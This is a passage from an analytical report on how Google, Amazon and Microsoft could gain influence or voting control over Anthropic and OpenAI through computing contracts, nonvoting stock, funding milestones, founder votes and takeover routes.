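| What Anthropic must do | Meet targets for revenue over the previous 12 months, and conditions in certain other computing contracts | Meet computing-capacity milestones, each of which unlocks $5 billion |
| If Anthropic misses a milestone | Google can defer the money tied to revenue | The next $5 billion does not become available |
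| What Anthropic blacked out | The revenue targets | The units of capacity |

Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. None of the terms Zinner describes would give Google or Amazon votes or a board seat if Anthropic missed a milestone. But Anthropic could lose funding after a miss and still owe the same minimum payments for computing.

Google can choose whether to defer the money, which gives it something to bargain with. It could offer to pay on time in return for something else, such as Anthropic agreeing to use certain chips for its next model.

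Amazon may have some control over whether Anthropic meets its milestones, because Amazon supplies much of the computing capacity. If Amazon built a data center late, it might be able to delay paying its $5 billion. The contract may rule this out, but the redactions Rijo found make that difficult to check.

The revenue targets can also affect Anthropic's decisions without bargaining. If Anthropic delayed a model for more safety testing, it would lose sales and might miss a target. The strength of the incentive to avoid a delay depends on how far revenue is above the targets, which only the companies know.

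Zinner also reports that Google and Amazon can each waive their own ownership cap. Google may therefore be able to exceed 14.99% without Anthropic's consent, which would make its cap a much weaker barrier than one Anthropic controlled. Any funding that the caps prevent from becoming stock remains an interest-free loan.

When its older loans to Anthropic mature, Amazon can also recover them by keeping money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. It is unlikely to do so while the loans can be converted into stock worth many times as much.

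### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud providers may favor other customers when computing capacity is short, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it. The draft that 龙 describes adds that relying on a few partners could make it harder for Anthropic to get computing capacity.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't evidence that a cloud company has done any of this. But they are more specific than the usual boilerplate, because they name particular companies and explain how those companies could use their positions.

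Nonvoting stock also makes the conflicts harder for outside investors to find. A prospectus has sections on a company's main shareholders and its dealings with related parties, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that the definitions of both depend on voting securities. Anthropic's relationships with Google and Amazon, which are among its largest, therefore fall outside those sections.

### Why Anthropic may be less dependent than it looks

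Anthropic buys computing capacity from many competing companies. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up only about 31% of the $895.4 billion it has agreed to spend on computing and infrastructure. Its other suppliers include SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai. If Amazon demanded too much, Google would have a good reason to offer Anthropic better terms, though this competition helps Anthropic much less when every supplier is short of chips.

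Some of the alternatives are also less secure. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, and its bill would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Either company can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could then lawfully threaten to withdraw capacity Anthropic already uses, and it wouldn't need any shares in Anthropic to do so. Google and Amazon apparently can't make that threat under their main contracts.

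Anthropic's cash is a stronger defense. At the end of September 2026, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion of commitments due over the next 12 months. It then raised more than $100 billion in the listing and private sale. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had about $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. It could therefore manage for now without the remaining $25 billion from Google and Amazon. But its total commitments are several times its cash, so in the longer run it depends on its revenue continuing to grow.

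The contracts also bind the cloud providers, and their stakes in Anthropic give them a reason not to harm it, since they would lose more from a fight than a supplier with no stake. Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $24 billion, more than twice the average annual minimum that Anthropic owes it.

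Anthropic depends more on Google and Amazon than they depend on it. Its minimum payments under the cloud contracts average about 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue and 1.5% of Amazon's.

### OpenAI's move away from exclusive supply

OpenAI once depended far more on a single cloud. Microsoft loosened its exclusive terms in January 2025 but kept a right of first refusal over new capacity.

In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing capacity, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. Under an April 2026 amendment to their agreement, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products still reach Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them.

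OpenAI now has several large suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle. Microsoft's $250 billion is about a third of the total. The tracker also lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. If Anthropic's part is $110 billion, OpenAI's is about $138 billion. Some of these figures are upper limits rather than firm orders.

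Microsoft can no longer use an exclusive contract or a first claim on new capacity to keep OpenAI from working with another cloud. But it is still one of OpenAI's largest suppliers, and OpenAI would struggle to replace that much capacity quickly. OpenAI has not disclosed the contracts in a public filing, and AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for most of their value, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has to pay Microsoft for capacity it doesn't use, as Anthropic does.

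### A test for influence without votes

One test of an investor's power is whether it could make the lab change a decision by threatening something it may lawfully do. The threat works only if carrying it out would harm the lab more than changing the decision would, and if the lab believes the investor would go through with it. The three hypothetical examples below rely on the disclosed terms, but their predictions about what Anthropic would do are inferences.

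Amazon wants Anthropic to train its next model on Amazon's chips instead of Google's. It can't simply cut off computing capacity it has promised, but it could threaten not to sell Anthropic any more. Anthropic would probably ignore the threat if Google or another supplier had spare capacity. During a severe shortage it might give in, because a delay in training the model could hurt it far more than switching chips.

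Google could threaten to promote Gemini more heavily to its cloud customers unless Anthropic offers new Claude features on Google's cloud the same day it offers them directly. This would probably be lawful, unless the companies' contract or competition law prevented it. Anthropic would probably agree, since the request would require little of it and the cloud marketplaces bring in so much revenue. The FTC's staff found that at least one lab had already accepted a similar term. Google would be much less likely to succeed if it used the same threat to choose Anthropic's chief executive.

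**Funding.** If Anthropic delayed a model for safety testing and missed a revenue target as a result, Google would have the right to defer its remaining $10 billion. Google could then offer to pay on time if Anthropic released the model sooner. Anthropic could refuse today, because $10 billion is about 4% of its September cash and listing proceeds combined. If it had spent most of that cash and still owed the cloud providers their minimum payments, the offer could well change the release date.

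## How a nonvoting stake could become voting control

If Google or Amazon could elect Anthropic's directors, that company would no longer have to bargain with the board. Neither can do so with the stock it holds now, but that could change if stock changes hands, charters are amended or founders leave. The table lists each route as open (the investor needs no permission), possible with consent, or blocked.

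| Route at Anthropic | Whose agreement it takes | Merger regulators told in advance | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting a cap or conversion limit | Apparently only the investor's | None | Open, but brings no votes |
| Buying Class A shares on the market | Nobody's, unless a contract forbids it | FTC and Justice Department | Open, but wins no board seats while the founders' share exists |
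| Selling Class N stock | A buyer's | FTC and Justice Department, if one buyer takes a large block | Open, but the votes go to the buyer |
| Amending the charter | The board's and the founders' | FTC and Justice Department | Possible with consent |
| Ending the founders' special vote | At least five of the seven founders must leave | None | Possible with consent, for three seats at most |
| Rescuing Anthropic from financial distress | The board's and probably the founders', or a bankruptcy court's | FTC and Justice Department | Possible with consent |
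| Hiring the staff and licensing the technology | Each employee's, and the board's for the license | Usually none | Hiring is open; the license needs consent |
| Electing a board majority with ordinary shares | | | Blocked while the trust keeps its share |

### Counting the votes

Anthropic has about 13.37 billion shares outstanding, including the extra stock its underwriters bought. Amazon holds 1.94 billion of them and Google 1.77 billion, all Class N. The Public Benefit Fund has another 847 million Class N shares. Based on the totals Anthropic announced at the closing, the six companies that bought stock privately alongside Google received about 193 million shares.

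Subtracting all of these leaves about 8.62 billion Class A shares, which carry voting rights. Some business partners may also own Class N stock from earlier funding rounds. If so, there are fewer Class A shares, and the percentages below are slightly too low.

### Lifting a cap or conversion limit

Google and Amazon can apparently each waive the limit on their own stake, but the extra stock would be nonvoting Class N. A larger stake would matter only if the stock later gained votes in some other way. Amazon could then vote 3.48 billion shares instead of 1.94 billion.

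### Buying Class A shares on the market

Anyone can buy Class A shares on Nasdaq, and the reported terms of Google's and Amazon's investments don't forbid either company from doing so. But companies often ask a strategic investor to sign a standstill, a promise not to buy more stock or seek control. The parts of its contracts that Anthropic blacked out may include standstills with Google and Amazon.

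Google's 14.99% cap presumably counts shares of every class. If the cap is based on outstanding shares, Google could buy about 233 million more without a waiver. The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, according to Zinner. At that price, the shares would cost Google about $21 billion and give it about 1.3% of the general vote. If Amazon's contracts allow it to buy on the market, it could get about 6.5% of the general vote for $100 billion.

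A competitor couldn't do this secretly, because at this price it would reach the US filing threshold with about 1.5 million shares, or less than 0.02% of Class A, and it would also have to tell Anthropic.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an investor can't overcome the founders' control by spending more, because more Class A stock can't dilute their 50.1%. An investor could own every Class A share and still be unable to elect a director if the founders objected.

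### Selling Class N stock to someone who can vote it

If Google and Amazon sold their 3.71 billion shares to unaffiliated buyers, the shares would generally become Class A stock. The number of Class A shares would rise from 8.62 billion to 12.33 billion, and the buyers would hold 3.71 ÷ 12.33 = 30.1% of them. Since Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, the buyers would get 30.1% × 49.9% = 15.0% of that vote.

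| Shares sold | Buyers' part of the general vote now | Buyers' part if the founders' special vote ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Google's | 8.5% | 17.0% |
| All of Amazon's | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| Both | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Both, plus the shares from Amazon's remaining notes | 18.9% | 37.9% |

None of the percentages in the middle column is enough to elect a director without the founders' support. The percentages in the right-hand column could be enough to elect at most three of the seven directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

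Google and Amazon would probably sell to many buyers, each of whom would get very few votes. A single buyer would need about $330 billion for both stakes and would have to notify the US agencies. The two companies may also have to wait before selling, since underwriters usually require large holders to keep their stock for some months after a listing.

Amazon could try to sell its shares to a friendly company and agree with it on how to vote them. But that agreement might make the buyer an affiliate, and then the shares would stay nonvoting.

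More simply, Amazon could sell its Class N shares on the market and use the money to buy Class A shares from other shareholders, leaving it with the same percentage of Anthropic, but with votes. If Google did this too, the table's figures for the buyers would apply to Google and Amazon. The rule that Class N stock gains votes only in someone else's hands is therefore weaker than it looks, unless a standstill also keeps the two companies from buying Class A.

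This swap would be expensive. If Amazon sold all its shares at the offering price, it would owe roughly $30 billion in federal tax on its gain, at the 21% corporate rate. In return, it would get only 9.2% of a vote that the founders control, though the swap would make more sense if the founders' share were about to disappear.

### Amending the charter

Anthropic could give Class N stock ordinary votes by amending its charter, but either the trust's directors or the founders could block this. Class A holders would probably get no separate vote on the amendment, because each of their shares would still have one vote.

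Even if both groups agreed, Google and Amazon would have only about 14% of the general vote between them.

To control the company, an investor would have to change the trust's powers as well. Before the listing, according to loops, the charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock agreed. In the charter, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust, and guessed that any such mechanism was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. Even if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, Google and Amazon would have to persuade people who have little reason to give them power.

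The trust itself might look like an easier target. It has four trustees and one vacancy, and Zinner reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. Three trustees could therefore decide who sits on the trust and, through it, who holds a majority of Anthropic's board seats. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so an investor can't openly buy its way in. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

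### If the founders leave or fall out

Founder LLC votes its 50.1% as a majority of its members decides. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four members can decide the vote when all seven are in place. The special vote ends only after five have left and 90 days have passed. If just four leave, two of the remaining three can direct a majority of the general vote. Winning over those two people would give an investor more control than hundreds of billions of dollars of Class A stock would.

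A deadlock among the founders could suspend the special vote for a single decision, because their share would then follow the Class A holders. The departure of one founder makes a deadlock more likely, because six members can tie on a yes-or-no question, while seven can't if they all take a side.

The end of the special vote would benefit Google and Amazon only if they swapped their shares for Class A stock, before or after it ended. Together they would then have 30.1% of the general vote. To reach a majority, they would need another 2.46 billion shares, worth about $218 billion at $88.91 a share. They could win an election without that majority if holders of less than 43% of the other Class A stock voted against them.

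The founders' Class A shares would be an obstacle, but one that may shrink. The founders now own about 1.67 billion of these shares, which would be 13.5% of Class A after such a swap. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did, they would keep less than 3% of Class A, plus any votes the recipients let them cast.

Those votes would still fill only three seats, so Mowshowitz concludes that the trust, rather than the stockholders, will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

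The trust's majority depends on keeping its seats full. One of its four seats was vacant in early October, according to loops. If that happened again after investors elected the other three directors, the board could split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive would break the tie if he was also a director. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

### A rescue in financial distress

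All these obstacles would be weaker if Anthropic were running out of money and couldn't make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon. Either company could provide cash or reduce its bills in exchange for voting stock, and the directors might have no better offer.

The board could issue new Class A shares without changing the charter if the charter authorized enough of them. Nasdaq generally requires a stockholder vote on a private sale of stock if the sale would change control of the company or would involve 20% or more of its stock at a discount. But Nasdaq can waive the vote if waiting for it would seriously threaten the company's survival.

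A rescuer could not gain control by buying new Class A stock alone. If Amazon bought 8.62 billion new shares, as many as exist now, it would have half of Class A but only 25% of the general vote. To gain control, a rescuer would also have to require the founders and the trust to give up their special shares. A desperate board might support such terms, as MPower's independent directors did when they gave control to two lenders.

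Bankruptcy could remove the special shares without their holders' agreement. A court can approve a plan that cancels the existing stock and gives new stock to creditors, who vote on the plan. Amazon would be a creditor for about $5 billion of notes, and Amazon and Google could both have much larger claims under their computing contracts. US bankruptcy law also requires such a plan to prohibit the reorganized company from issuing nonvoting stock, so any shares Google or Amazon received in it would have voting rights.

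Anthropic is far from this situation. Its September cash and the proceeds of the listing come to about three and a half times the payments due in the following 12 months. An ordinary rescue requires the board's consent, but that requirement is a much weaker protection when the alternative is failure.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

An investor might not need control of a lab if it could hire the lab's staff and license its models. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot developer in which it already had a stake. It hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the staff, and it got a nonexclusive license to the company's technology. Press reports at the time put the price at about $650 million, mostly for the license. Inflection continued as a separate company, and Microsoft gained no votes in it.

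US merger filing rules cover purchases of voting stock and assets. Employment contracts and nonexclusive licenses generally fall outside them, so a deal made up of these can go ahead without a filing. The CMA could review the Inflection deal because it looked at what Microsoft had gained in practice. According to Weil, the regulator found "economic continuity" between Inflection's earlier work on models and chatbots and the same team's later work at Microsoft.

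The CMA cleared the deal partly because Inflection had no strong ability to innovate compared with its competitors. The CMA would be very unlikely to conclude the same about Anthropic or OpenAI, so a similar deal with either lab would probably face a much harder review.

Google and Amazon could start hiring Anthropic's staff now, because California law generally prevents employers from enforcing agreements not to join a competitor. But many employees own valuable Anthropic stock, and Google or Amazon would have to persuade thousands of people rather than the staff of a small startup. Hiring five of the founders could also end the special vote if they left Founder LLC, although the trust would keep its four seats.

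The license would be harder to get because Anthropic would have to agree to it. According to loops, the pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. That notice would give the trust time to act through its directors.

Microsoft is in a much stronger position at OpenAI because it already has a license to the technology and would mainly need the people. No cap or voting rule prevents it from repeating its November 2023 offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so hiring is the route most open to it.

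### Microsoft's routes to votes at OpenAI

Buying more OpenAI stock would not let Microsoft choose any directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, and shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation owned another 47%. Buying all of that 47% would give Microsoft 74%, enough for the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. But it could remove at most one-third of the board in 12 months, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

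Microsoft's shares could gain votes for directors only with the Foundation's written approval. If the Foundation gave all ordinary stock that right and the October 2025 percentages still held, Microsoft would be the largest voter. It would need another 23 percentage points for a majority, or about half of the shares that neither it nor the Foundation owns. If its stake has since fallen to 24%, it would need 26 points. Those votes would have to come from allies, unless many other holders didn't vote. Microsoft would probably have to file with the US agencies first, and the Foundation would have to notify the California Attorney General.

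The Foundation's directors, most of whom have also sat on the company's board, would thus make the decision. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer, as Zico Kolter does.

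Even with a majority of OpenAI's board, Microsoft would not fully control OpenAI's products. A safety committee within the Foundation can block the release of a model, including one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

If OpenAI needed a rescue, Microsoft could ask the Foundation for votes in return for money, but the Foundation would have to agree. Microsoft can't vote for directors in any other way while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock.

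### A takeover by an outsider

An outside bidder for Anthropic would first need an agreement with the board, where the trust's directors have a majority. It would then need a majority of the general vote, which the founders can give or refuse on their own. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic apparently doesn't have to accept the highest price.

Google and Amazon generally have no vote on a merger, but they could probably ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and make the buyer pay it in cash. Together they hold more than $300 billion of stock, so the possibility of such a claim could make some bids hard to finance.

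A bidder could bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. If it bought both companies' stakes and every Class A share that the founders don't own, it would spend about $950 billion at $88.91 a share and still have only 43% of the general vote. If the founders' special vote had ended, it would have 86% and could fill three board seats, but the trust's directors could still refuse a merger.

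Delaware law might stop such a bidder sooner. Unless a listed company opts out, anyone who acquires 15% or more of its voting power without the board's prior approval generally can't merge with it for three years. Buying Google's and Amazon's stakes alone would give a bidder almost exactly 15%.

A buyer of the whole company would have to pay even more, because the price would also include options, staff awards and Amazon's notes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, at $97.17 a share. That implies about 18 billion shares, compared with the 13.4 billion now outstanding. At a bid of $88.91 a share, the shares Amazon could get from its remaining notes would alone add about $138 billion to the price.

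Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic affect a bid for the company more than their stock does. Google had no contractual veto when the CMA examined its partnership in 2024, but Google and Amazon could consult with management on significant business issues, which would surely include a sale of the company. The FTC's staff also found a right to advance notice in at least one partnership, and Google or Amazon may hold that right. An investor that heard of a bid early could prepare a rival offer or try to persuade the board to refuse it.

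A bidder would also take over Anthropic's computing commitments, including at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon. A bidder with its own cloud business, such as Oracle, would be paying two of its main competitors for years. But Google and Amazon could make a friendly takeover easier by agreeing to sell their shares to the bidder.

A bidder for OpenAI first needs the Foundation's approval. In February 2025, under the earlier structure, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board unanimously rejected the offer within days. A buyer today would also have to accept Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which could discourage a competitor more than Microsoft's minority vote on a merger would.
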